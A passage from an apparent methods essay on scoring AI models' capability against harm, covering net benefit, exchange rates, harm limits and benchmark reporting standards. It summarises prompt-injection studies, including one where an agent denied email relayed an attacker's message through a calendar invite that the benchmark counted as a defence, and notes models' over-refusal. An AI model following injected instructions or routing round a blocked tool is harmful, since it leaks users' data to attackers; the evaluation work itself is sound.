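| Closeness to a perfect score | (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a) | 7 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Ratio of capability to harm, a ÷ (1 − b) | a ÷ (1 − b) | 1.3 | 60 | 0.18 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a point of safety is worth from 0.02 to 60 points of completion, depending on the score. The ratio gives the highest figure because its exchange rate is the ratio itself. Sonnet had two unsafe episodes out of 224. If it had only one, its ratio would double, which would offset losing half of its completed tasks. Llama 3.3 was unsafe in 93% of its episodes, yet under the ratio a point of safety is worth only 0.18 points of completion for it.

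*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui et al., 2026) combines two safety measures with a harmonic mean. It gives agents add-on "skills" with hidden risks, taken from public marketplaces, and measures how often the agent avoids the risky action and how often it warns the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided the action in 47.2% of cases and gave a warning in 19.8%, so one point of warnings is worth 5.7 points of avoidance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which avoided the action in 82.1% of cases and gave a warning in 79.9%, it is worth 1.06 points. If Gemini warned users 10 points more often but took the risky action 15 points more often, its score would rise from about 28 to about 31.

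Closeness to a perfect score has the opposite weakness. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, rank 26 language models by their distance from the point where safety and capability are both 1:

score = 1 − √(((1 − a)² + (1 − b)²) ÷ 2)

They rejected the simple average because it rewards a gain on one score as much as a balanced gain on both, and the root mean square because it can reward a large gain on one score at the expense of the other. Their formula encourages balance, but it gives a model that is already fairly safe almost no credit for removing its last few failures. For a model like Sonnet, those failures may each matter far more than 0.02 points of completion.

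*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the CoSA score to compare methods of controlling what a model will answer. Each answer gets a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, which counts as positive if the answer is safe and negative if it is unsafe. The CoSA score is the average over all answers. A refusal scores about 0, so preventing one fully helpful unsafe answer offsets the loss of one fully helpful safe answer. This one-to-one exchange rate applies even if the unsafe answer explains how to make a weapon and the safe one suggests a recipe.

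The exchange rate falls if the harmful answer is less helpful. This makes sense for weapon instructions, which do less damage when they are vague. It makes less sense for abuse, which can hurt someone without being helpful at all. The model would then receive no penalty for it.

CoSA penalises blanket refusal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers 97.6% of the time, against 95.9% for Si and colleagues' own model, but its CoSA score was lower (0.154 against 0.201) because it refused so often. When most answers are unsafe, the score has no sensible exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. For example, if only 30% of answers are safe and helpfulness is unrelated to safety, making every answer more helpful lowers the score.

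A changing exchange rate can make sense, since a company might reasonably care more about capability when a model can barely do its job. But an unsafe episode does the same damage to its victim whether the model had 200 others or none, which is a good reason to give every unsafe episode of the same kind the same value. Anyone who prefers a harmonic mean should explain why that value ought to depend on the model's other scores.

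### The value judgement in λ

Net benefit still depends on a value judgement, the choice of λ, but the other scores contain one too. Someone who takes a simple average has chosen an exchange rate of 1, and someone who uses a ratio has chosen 60 for one model and 0.18 for another, probably without knowing it. With net benefit, readers can see the exchange rate and replace it with their own.

Buyers often don't need an exact value for λ. Two buyers who set λ at 1 and 5 disagree a great deal about the value of safety, but both should choose Claude Sonnet 4.6 over GLM-5.1 because both settings are above 0.59.

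The more serious worry is that most readers will accept whatever λ they are given. A company selling GLM-5.1 could report net benefit at λ = 0.5, a company selling Sonnet could report it at λ = 1, and each would come first in its own table. Showing results over a wide range of λ makes this selective reporting harder. So does publishing the underlying scores, as *Trust No Tool* does in every results table.

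With a constant λ, enough capability can also offset any amount of harm. At λ = 1, a model whose task completion rate is 40 percentage points higher than its comparator's has a positive net benefit even if its rate of unsafe episodes is 39 points higher, however severe the harm in those episodes.

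## Severity, and harms that no gain should buy

Net benefit and ratios both count all unsafe episodes as equally bad, and both allow enough completed tasks to make up for any number of them.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, although 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as weight or money, also has a true zero.

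A ratio of two levels, such as Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift ratio, needs a scale with a true zero. The ICER divides one difference by another, so it needs only a scale with equal intervals. The same is true of net benefit, and adding 10 to every harm score changes neither measure.

On a harm scale from 1 to 5, the lowest grade often means "low harm" rather than none, and the step from 4 to 5 may be far larger than the step from 1 to 2. Suppose model A gives 90 answers rated 1 and 10 answers rated 5, while all 100 of model B's answers are rated 2. A has the lower mean rating, 1.4 against 2.0. But if the five grades stand for damage of $10, $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, A does about $10,000 of damage per answer on average and B does $100.

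Researchers often average such ratings. *ManagerBench* (2025), for example, compares people's and models' mean ratings on a seven-point harm scale. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) cites critics from several disciplines who object that averaging ordinal ratings can't produce an interval scale. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), averaging can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, and collecting more data doesn't help. The paper recommends a Rasch model, which estimates the spacing between grades from the ratings themselves and corrects for strict or lenient judges. However, that spacing reflects how readily judges move from one grade to the next, not how much damage each grade involves.

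Agreement between judges doesn't show that the steps on a rating scale are in the right order. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted statistical models to ratings by language models and found that the steps on some scales were out of order, even though the raters agreed closely on most items.

Capability scores have the same problem. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often choose metrics because they rank models correctly, without requiring the distances between scores to be meaningful. Raising a success rate from 90% to 99% gains 9 points, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9, but each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. A user who cares about reliability might value the two steps equally, while a ratio counts the first as worth ten times as much as the second.

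The share of unsafe episodes has a true zero and equal steps as a measure of how often episodes are unsafe. It measures the amount of harm only if all unsafe episodes are equally bad.

### How the QALY gets its units

Health economists designed QALYs to be added up. One way to value a state of health is to ask people how many years in full health they would accept in place of ten years in that state. An answer of eight years gives the state a value of 0.8. Death counts as 0, and states that people consider worse than death get negative values. Because the answers come from trade-offs, a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is supposed to be worth as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

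QALYs are still disputed. Adding them across people treats a gain of 0.1 for each of ten patients as equal to a gain of 1 for one patient, the assumption behind Oregon's ranking of tooth caps. Disability advocates object that extending a disabled person's life can count for less than extending someone else's, and US law bars Medicare from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers. Even NICE departs from simple addition, multiplying QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for some severe conditions.

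Adding QALYs is controversial even after all this work, and adding grades of AI harm is harder to defend because the people who design the grades usually haven't asked anyone how many harms of one grade are as bad as one of the next.

### A leak behind a zero

We can still learn a lot from severity grades even if the intervals between them aren't equal. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded the worst action an agent took when an attacker had hidden instructions in its data. The tests used AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, a calendar and files. Three of the four models never took a harmful action, so the results below are for the fourth, GPT-4o mini, with 50 episodes in each column. Spotlighting is a defence that marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions.

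| Level | Worst result | No defence | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | 15 | 19 |
| L1 | Harmful attempt, blocked | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | Reversible, affects only the user | 0 | 0 |
| L3 | Irreversible, affects only the user | 4 | 4 |
| L4 | Reaches another person or shared data | 30 | 24 |
| L5 | Gives someone new access or powers | 0 | 1 |
| L6 | Chain of increasingly harmful actions | 1 | 2 |

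In a separate test of 55 episodes, a filter that removed dangerous tools cut the attack success rate from 40% to 0%. But one episode still reached L4. The agent could no longer send email, so it passed on the attacker's message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. AgentDojo's check looked only for an email, so it recorded a successful defence.

The results for spotlighting show how much depends on the spacing of the levels. It lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, and the mean level fell from 2.76 to 2.50. But it replaced six L4 episodes with four harmless ones, one L5 and one L6. If each level is twice as bad as the one below, the L5 and L6 episodes together are exactly as bad as the six L4 episodes. If each level is more than twice as bad, spotlighting increased the total harm. (The rise from one to three episodes at L5 or L6 could easily be chance.)

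Even the order of the levels is debatable, because the scale ignores what the agent sends or deletes. Emailing a harmless note to a stranger ranks above permanently deleting the only copy of a contract. Three language-model judges agreed closely on the levels (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but all three wrongly rated every L6 chain as L4.

### Weighting severity by likelihood

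A severe harm that almost nobody could carry out may matter less than a moderate one that anybody could. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, therefore propose

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the harm, given the model's response

They infer the probability from execution cost, which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated severity and cost from 1 to 5, and people checked a sample of the cost ratings.

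The weighting showed a mismatch between benchmarks and real use. Harmful requests in two collections of real conversations had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13, while the average for four common benchmarks was 1.47 times as high. Models also tended to refuse difficult requests more reliably. Among requests of severity 3, gpt-oss-20b complied with 34.4% of the easiest to carry out and none of the hardest. A benchmark full of difficult requests could therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

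Multiplying severity by likelihood is right in principle, but it requires a true zero on both scales, which 1-to-5 ratings don't have. Chen and colleagues say only that likelihood falls as cost rises, so suppose likelihood is 6 minus cost. A harm with severity 5 and cost 5 then scores 5, and a harm with severity 2 and cost 1 scores 10. But if damage grows a hundredfold with each grade of severity and likelihood falls tenfold with each grade of cost, the expected damage from the first harm is 100 times that from the second.

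The formula also doesn't subtract the harm that would happen without the model. A stabbing is easy to carry out, but an attacker hardly needs instructions for it. Severity combined with the extra successes a model causes, as measured in an uplift trial, would better show the value of a refusal.

### When failures become more harmful

Fogelson and colleagues make a related argument about time. If a model fails on a share ε of occasions, and the harm from each failure is multiplied by r every year, then after t years

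expected harm = ε × r^t

With r = 2, a model line whose failure rate stays at 1% does eight times as much harm per use after three years. The failure rate would have to halve every year to keep harm per use constant. A developer who compares this year's model with last year's using the same λ per unsafe episode would miss the increase.

The argument depends on r, which Fogelson and colleagues use as an illustration and don't estimate. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, because it scores how severe and usable models' harmful outputs were. Across models, the score correlated only weakly with general capability (0.35), and the correlation wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.149). Within Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, the score rose from 0.40 for the 9-billion-parameter model to 0.66 for the 27-billion one, but the 122-billion model, which uses about 10 billion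 parameters at a time, scored 0.63. These scores are for text, and harm from agents may grow faster, since people are likely to give a more capable agent more access and larger tasks.

A comparison between models can sometimes hold despite this uncertainty. In Jia and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.1 was unsafe about 18 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet's unsafe episodes would have to be about 18 times as harmful on average as GLM's to do the same total harm.

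### Two scores for one trait

Even perfectly spaced scores would be of little use if the capability and harm tests measured the same thing. Suppose both depend only on a general ability t:

- capability score = a + b × t
- harm score = c − d × t

For each unit increase in t from one model to another, capability lost changes by −b and harm avoided changes by d, so the ratio is −b ÷ d for every pair of models. It reflects how the two tests are scaled and gives no information about any particular model.

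The ratio is more misleading in the opposite case, when a harm test requires skill. The harm score then rises with t, and the ratio is b ÷ d, a positive number that looks like a real trade-off between safety and capability. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful multi-step tasks, has some of this problem because it counts a failed attempt as safe. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of 18 models, 0.89, but that score alone doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts.

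An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks doesn't support a blanket claim that such tests measure only capability. In R-Judge, models read records of agents' actions and label them safe or unsafe. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For accuracy on safe records alone, the correlation was only 0.16. So how closely a score tracks capability can depend on how it is calculated from the same labels.

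R-Judge's headline metric, F1, has a different weakness, which is that it gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. It combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models.

AgentHarm has better evidence in its favour. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm's safety score and resistance to harmful requests in a separate test. This suggests that the score reflects more than general knowledge, but the two tests measure similar behaviour, so the correlation doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

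A judge can also conflate two traits that the tests measure separately. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which GPT-4o-mini rated answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate scoring models. Changing the weight on safety barely changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings, so anyone relying on them could have concluded that there was almost no trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

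### The case for limits

Even with good units and separate traits, someone could object to trading some harms for capability at all. A developer who sets λ too low for minor errors can raise it after seeing the results, but raising it can't undo a death or make leaked private records secret again.

Net benefit also adds up gains and losses no matter who gets them. When an agent finalises a building permit too early, the sum can be positive even if nobody compensates the future occupants for the extra risk of fire. A limit on that risk gives them some protection that doesn't depend on how useful the agent is to the applicant.

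Catastrophes are a further reason, because benchmarks rarely show them. Suppose one model does $1 of damage in every task, and another does $1 million of damage in one task in a million. The average damage is the same, but a benchmark of 1,000 tasks has a 99.9% chance of finding no damage from the second model. *SHARP* (2026) criticises safety evaluations for relying on averages that hide how harm is distributed. λ could in theory account for catastrophes by weighting them very heavily, but nobody knows how probable they are, and a small error in that estimate could reverse the decision.

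### The price inside a limit

The main objection to limits is that they also set a rate for trading capability against harm, though less openly. Suppose a developer requires its guardrails to block at least 65% of unsafe calls. In Sigdel and Baral's tests, only P4 meets this limit, and choosing it over P3 loses 0.79 points of task success for each extra point of unsafe calls blocked. Someone who thinks that loss is too large should object to the limit.

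A limit also treats nearly identical results very differently. If the maximum unsafe rate is 5%, a cut from 5.1% to 4.9% justifies any loss of capability, but a further cut to zero justifies none.

Separate limits can also waste capability. Suppose two products are used equally and fail equally badly, and that tightening the limit by one point lowers the first product's capability by 2 points and the second's by 0.2. Relaxing the first limit and tightening the second, each by one point, would leave total harm the same and gain a net 1.8 points of capability.

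Setting the limit at zero doesn't avoid these problems. Almost any useful system has some chance of causing serious harm, so a limit of literally zero would rule out almost all of them. Testing also can't confirm that a failure rate is zero. Even showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent episodes without a failure.

These objections show that a limit needs a justification, just as λ does, but not that using λ is always better than setting a limit. A developer may have good reason to believe that a certain risk is unacceptable without being able to say how much capability would make it acceptable.

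### A limit that produces λ

Constrained training makes the connection between limits on harm and penalties for harm exact. An early example for language models is Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harm. The cost model also learned from labels of safe and unsafe answers, so a positive cost means an answer is harmful and a negative cost means it is harmless.

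They wanted the most helpful model whose every answer had a cost of zero or less. Because training couldn't guarantee that, they settled for a limit on the average cost. The training then works roughly as follows:

1. Adjust the language model to increase average reward − λ × (average cost − limit).
2. If the average cost is above the limit, raise λ. If it is below, lower λ.
3. Repeat both steps.

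For any λ, the first step maximises net benefit, with helpfulness as capability and cost as harm. But the developer chooses the limit rather than λ, and training finds the λ needed to meet it.

After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators rated the model as more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 and found that none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. This is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it seems, because in an idealised version of the problem, a fixed weight equal to the final λ would give the same result. The method's advantage may therefore come from adjusting λ during training or from the gaps between the weights tested.

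Chittepu and colleagues use the same idea without retraining the model. Their method generates several answers and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. They call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness", after the economists' term for the value of slightly relaxing a limit. If the model already meets the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise, it is the smallest value that brings the average cost down to the limit. Binary search can find this value because average cost never rises as λ increases. For Llama 3.2 3B it was 0.6, since lower values left the average cost above the limit and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

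That 0.6 would change with the limit, the language model or the scoring models, so it isn't a general guide to how heavily to weigh harm. The scores also come from comparisons between answers. A large difference in harm scores means that people are very likely to judge one answer more harmful, but that answer wouldn't necessarily do much more damage.

A limit on average cost is also much weaker than the original aim. Harmless answers have negative costs, so nine answers at −1 can offset one at +9. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the average can miss rare but severe failures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the average stays within the limit, and proposes a training method that meets the limit with a specified high probability. This method accounts for chance variation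 in the data, but harmless answers can still offset a harmful one.

### A limit first, then net benefit

A developer can combine the two approaches by removing every option that breaks a limit and then choosing the remaining option with the highest net benefit. Of the seven models Jia and colleagues tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would meet a 5% limit on the unsafe rate. Sonnet has the higher net benefit at any λ because it dominates Haiku on the point estimates.

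The developer also has to decide how certain it must be before passing a model. Haiku's unsafe rate was 3.6%, but its 95% interval extends to about 7%, while Sonnet's extends to about 3%. If the whole interval must lie below 5%, only Sonnet passes.

At λ = 0.5, the limit rules out GLM-5.1, which would have been the best choice, and leaves Sonnet, whose net benefit is 1.3 points lower. A developer who considers that loss too large can relax the limit. At λ = 1, Sonnet is the best choice even without the limit, so the limit doesn't reduce net benefit.

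Combining a limit with a penalty makes the most sense when the limit covers only harms severe enough to need one. A developer using Owiredu-Ashley's scale could set a maximum rate for L5 and L6 and penalize the lower levels, with a separate λ for each. Wrongly deleting a draft would then lower an agent's score without disqualifying it. An agent that gave attackers access to company files more often than the limit allows would be disqualified, however many tasks it completed. Irreversible deletions are only L3 on this scale, so some of them might need their own limit.

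## What a benchmark report should contain

A developer who wants to set a limit on harm and then choose by net benefit needs capability and harm scores for every option, with a measure of their uncertainty. Many safety benchmarks publish less. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 graded the severity of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their grades. Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, including reporting uncertainty and stating whose values define harm, but none of them addresses how much capability a safer model loses.

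The table sets out a reporting standard that covers both capability and harm. Most of it is established practice in health economics. The items marked "new" are proposals.

| What to report | Why | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores for every option, and both differences from a named comparator | A ratio hides the direction and size of each change | Established |
| A 95% interval for each difference | A gap of a few episodes may be chance | Established |
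| The covariance of the two differences | The uncertainty of net benefit depends on it | New |
| Dominance, in words | A negative ratio can belong to the best option or the worst | Established |
| The frontier, with incremental ratios | An average ratio can hide a bad last step | Established |
| Net benefit over a range of λ | Readers value harm differently | Established, usually as an acceptability curve |
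| Any limit on harm, and the net benefit lost by meeting it | A limit also sets an exchange rate | New |
| Who chose λ, and for what use | The right λ depends on who bears the harm and how often it arises | Partly established |
| Results for each task | Other people can check and reuse them | New as a requirement |

### Comparators, covariance and raw results

Almost any safeguard looks effective compared with no safeguard at all, so a developer should also compare a new safeguard with the best one available, or explain why they didn't.

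The covariance between harm and capability scores matters when both come from the same tasks, as in Jia and colleagues' tests of agents under pressure. At λ = 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has about an 88% chance of a higher net benefit than GLM-5.1 if the models' differences in harm and capability are uncorrelated. But an agent that gives in to pressure often fails at its original task too, so harm avoided and capability lost are probably negatively correlated. A correlation of −0.5 would lower the chance to 84%, and one of +0.5 would raise it to 94%.

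Readers need to be able to redo a report's calculations, as a table in Yu and colleagues' review shows. The table estimates how often Claude 3 Haiku would answer harmful requests in real use by multiplying the share of such requests it answers by how common they are. For violence and extremism, the table gives 1.15% of all requests, but its inputs (80.6% refused, 0.79% of requests) give 0.15%. For sexual content, it gives 0.12%, but its inputs (84.8% refused, 5.93% of requests) give 0.90%. After correction, sexual content looks worse than violence and extremism, and readers can make this correction only because the table includes the inputs.

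Publishing the results for each task would let readers check a benchmark in the same way and calculate the covariance themselves. Yu and colleagues also recommend recording the exact model version, prompts, judge and date of access. *Reproducibility of published model-based cancer drug cost-effectiveness analyses* points out that a badly designed model can also be reproducible, so reporting all this doesn't guarantee a good benchmark.

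### What CHEERS 2022 asks for

Health economists have a 28-item reporting checklist, which Husereau, Drummond and colleagues (2022) published as the *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement*. Their longer guide, *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards (CHEERS) 2022 Explanation and Elaboration*, explains each item.

The guide recommends reporting the mean costs and outcomes for each option first, with ICERs and net benefits as optional additions. It advises against reporting negative ICERs and recommends stating the threshold behind any net benefit and the threshold's source. It recommends the cost-effectiveness plane for showing dominance. It allows intervals for the differences in cost and effect to show uncertainty, but describes them as potentially misleading and suggests planes and acceptability curves as alternatives.

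CHEERS doesn't list covariances among the items to report. It leaves constrained optimisation, health economics' closest equivalent to a limit on harm, to other guidance. It encourages authors to share working models with reviewers, but doesn't require them to publish results for individual patients.

Three other CHEERS items would suit AI benchmarks. Authors should say whether they wrote an analysis plan, how the effects differ among people, and who paid for the study. An analysis plan written in advance would stop a developer from trying several capability tests and reporting the one on which its safeguard lowers the score least. Disclosing funding matters because many developers test their own models.

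### Do authors comply?

Health-economic studies follow CHEERS unevenly. Husereau and colleagues cite a sample of 50 articles that mentioned the earlier version, of which only 42% used it appropriately. *Considering research waste in economic evaluations of low-dose computed tomography screening* found that only 6 of 45 lung-screening evaluations published since 2014 declared using CHEERS. Some of the others may have reported the same information without mentioning CHEERS.

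Reviews that check the contents of papers are more encouraging. *Economic evidence of alternative formulations and routes of administration* rated 30 of 38 studies good or excellent. *Methodological drivers, reporting completeness, and transferability in HPV vaccination economic evaluations* rated 15 of 33 studies highly complete, 16 moderate and 2 low. Average completeness rose from 72.0% for studies from 2004–2010 to 81.6% for those from 2018–2025, but these averages don't show that CHEERS caused the rise. Industry-funded studies averaged 73.0%, compared with 81.3% for the rest.

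The gaps tend to be in items a benchmark standard would also need. The HPV studies reported comparators well but the treatment of uncertainty less consistently. *The cost-effectiveness of syphilis screening in pregnant women* found several papers that didn't say where to find publicly available models. None of the 18 studies in *Economic evaluations of next-generation sequencing for targeted therapy* reported an analysis plan.

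AI conferences could expect similar results from a voluntary checklist. They would probably do better to require a file of task-level results for publication, since an editor can immediately see whether it is included.

### A worked report on unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove particular information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to make models forget ten of 200 invented authors, after the models had learned answers to 20 questions about each. The harm score is the word overlap (F1, from 0 to 100) between the model's answers and the correct ones on the 200 questions about those ten authors. The capability score is the same measure on the 3,800 questions about the other 190.

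All three methods train the model to become less likely to give the unwanted answers:

- Gradient difference (GD) also trains it on correct answers about the other authors.
- KL minimisation (KL) keeps its predictions about the other authors close to the original model's.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the unwanted answers, and pushes less hard as each becomes less likely.

The comparator is the original model, which amounts to doing nothing. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 95% intervals in brackets, are:

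| Option | Harm score | Capability score | Harm avoided | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 49.8 | 50.2 | 0 | 0 |
| KL | 47.9 | 50.4 | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.4) | −0.3 (−0.6 to 0.0) |
| GD | 43.5 | 48.7 | 6.3 (4.7 to 7.8) | 1.5 (1.1 to 1.8) |
| NPO | 27.0 | 34.4 | 22.9 (20.6 to 25.2) | 15.8 (15.2 to 16.3) |

The two scores come from separate sets of questions, so sampling the questions adds no covariance between them. KL dominates doing nothing on the point estimates, and the intervals imply a probability of about 97% that it really does. However, the intervals don't cover variation between training runs, because Lin and colleagues tested only one trained model per method.

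Doing nothing is therefore off the frontier. Moving from KL to GD loses 0.42 points of capability for each point of harm avoided, and moving from GD to NPO loses 0.86. KL is the best choice if λ is below 0.42, GD if it is between 0.42 and 0.86, and NPO if it is higher. Net benefit over doing nothing shows the same pattern:

| Option | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
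| KL | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| GD | −1.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 11.1 |
| NPO | −15.8 | −10.1 | −4.4 | 7.1 | 30.0 |

If Lin and colleagues had tested only GD and NPO, doing nothing would have been best for λ below 0.24, GD for λ between 0.24 and 0.86, and NPO for λ above 0.86. The average ratio is 0.24 for GD and 0.69 for NPO, so a reader who ranked the two by ratio would pick GD at every λ. Adding KL makes the ranking worse, because KL's ratio is −0.15 and it would rank first at every λ.

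The values of λ at which the choice changes are uncertain. The published intervals compare each method with the original model, not with the other methods. If errors for different methods are independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.85 for the switch from KL to GD, and from 0.73 to 1.04 for the switch from GD to NPO. The methods were tested on the same questions, so the true intervals are probably narrower. With results for each question, a reader could calculate how much narrower.

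Converting points back into answers makes λ easier to choose. A point of capability covers 19 times as many questions as a point of harm, so if users ask every question equally often, λ = 1 means that one private answer matters as much as 19 ordinary ones. GD beats KL if a private answer matters more than about 8 ordinary ones, and NPO beats GD if it matters more than about 16. A company could choose λ itself, but the authors whose information leaks would bear the harm, so the company should report whether anyone consulted people in their position.

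A privacy rule might also set a limit. Lin and colleagues define successful unlearning by limits on how much of the information anyone can recover and how much capability is lost. If the limit on recovery were a harm score of 30, only NPO would meet it, and for someone with a λ of 0.5, its net benefit would be 6.0 points lower than GD's. Even then, the information might not be gone, because F1 can miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

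The report should also say which system it covers. Lin and colleagues explain that GD dominates NPO on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. But when they gave the Qwen models a memory and a search tool, NPO became the best of the three methods for any λ between 0.55 and 1.97. They didn't test the original model with these additions, so we can't tell whether any of the methods beats leaving the model unchanged in the complete agent.

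### The case against any single number

Some researchers would publish only the separate scores. Lin and colleagues report their two F1 scores separately because combining them would obscure the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* makes the same argument about robustness, usefulness and computing cost.

Its results are a good reason to be cautious about combined scores. With the defensive prompt, Kimi-K3 was more robust than Claude Opus 4.8 and scored higher for usefulness under attack (1.56 against 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 2). But it made 12.7 searches and page visits per question, against 8.4 for Claude. To combine these results into one score, a benchmark's designers would have to decide how to weigh robustness against usefulness and how much to deduct for each extra search. The right deduction depends on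 what a search costs whoever is paying for it, which the designers can't know.

The reply is that people who have to choose will combine the scores anyway, at a rate nobody has stated. This has happened to CHEERS. Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage adding up its items into a score, because nobody has validated a way to do it. Yet the review of sequencing studies gives each item up to one point, for a maximum of 28, and the review of drug formulations also turns the checklist into a score. *Cost-Effectiveness Analyses of Digital Health Technology for Improving the Uptake of Vaccination* reports a mean "CHEERS score" of 19.7. When every item is worth the same, a study loses as many points for a vague title as for a missing analysis of uncertainty.

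Evaluators can answer most of the objection by publishing net benefit over a range of λ alongside the separate scores. The objection is stronger when nobody can say what a point of harm means outside the benchmark, or when there are several criteria and each needs its own exchange rate. In those cases, evaluators should leave out net benefit, publish the separate scores, and say which options dominate which.

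### Time saved, and when a ratio is enough

Lijo has already applied the cost-effectiveness plane to claims that AI saves time. The two axes are the time saved and the change in the share of finished work that contains an error. Lijo sorts nine published results this way, and most are either dominant or dominated on their point estimates. One exception is a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 took 119 seconds longer per case but reasoned better. Lijo could calculate a break-even cost per error only for consultants who used GPT-4, because theirs was the only trade-off with quality reported as an error rate.

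Lijo offers a ten-item checklist instead of choosing a price for an error. The checklist includes an interval around the change in errors, the break-even cost when there is a trade-off, a separate column for the cost of running the model, and a blind audit of work finished with and without the tool. AI benchmarks could similarly hide from the judge which model or safeguard produced each answer.

One of Lijo's own experiments shows how a ratio can help decide whether saving time is worth the extra errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 financial briefs drafted by another model, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told in the prompt that only 3% did, it looked up fewer figures, which saved about 21 minutes per brief by the time values in the prompt. But it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. It therefore saved about 95 minutes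 per extra error, which wasn't worth it because the prompt counted each error as 600 minutes lost. The 95% interval for the increase in errors runs from 10 to 35 percentage points. If the time saved is treated as exact, the ratio is between 60 and 210 minutes per extra error, so the saving isn't worth it anywhere in that range.

This ratio is safe to report because it compares one option with one comparator and the direction of both changes is clear. Its denominator is well away from zero, readers outside the experiment can understand minutes per error, and Lijo publishes both differences beside the ratio. An incremental ratio between neighbours on a frontier can meet the same conditions, but the step from KL to GD does not, because its interval is wide and a point of F1 means little to most readers. In such cases, the two differences belong in the abstract and the ratio in the table.
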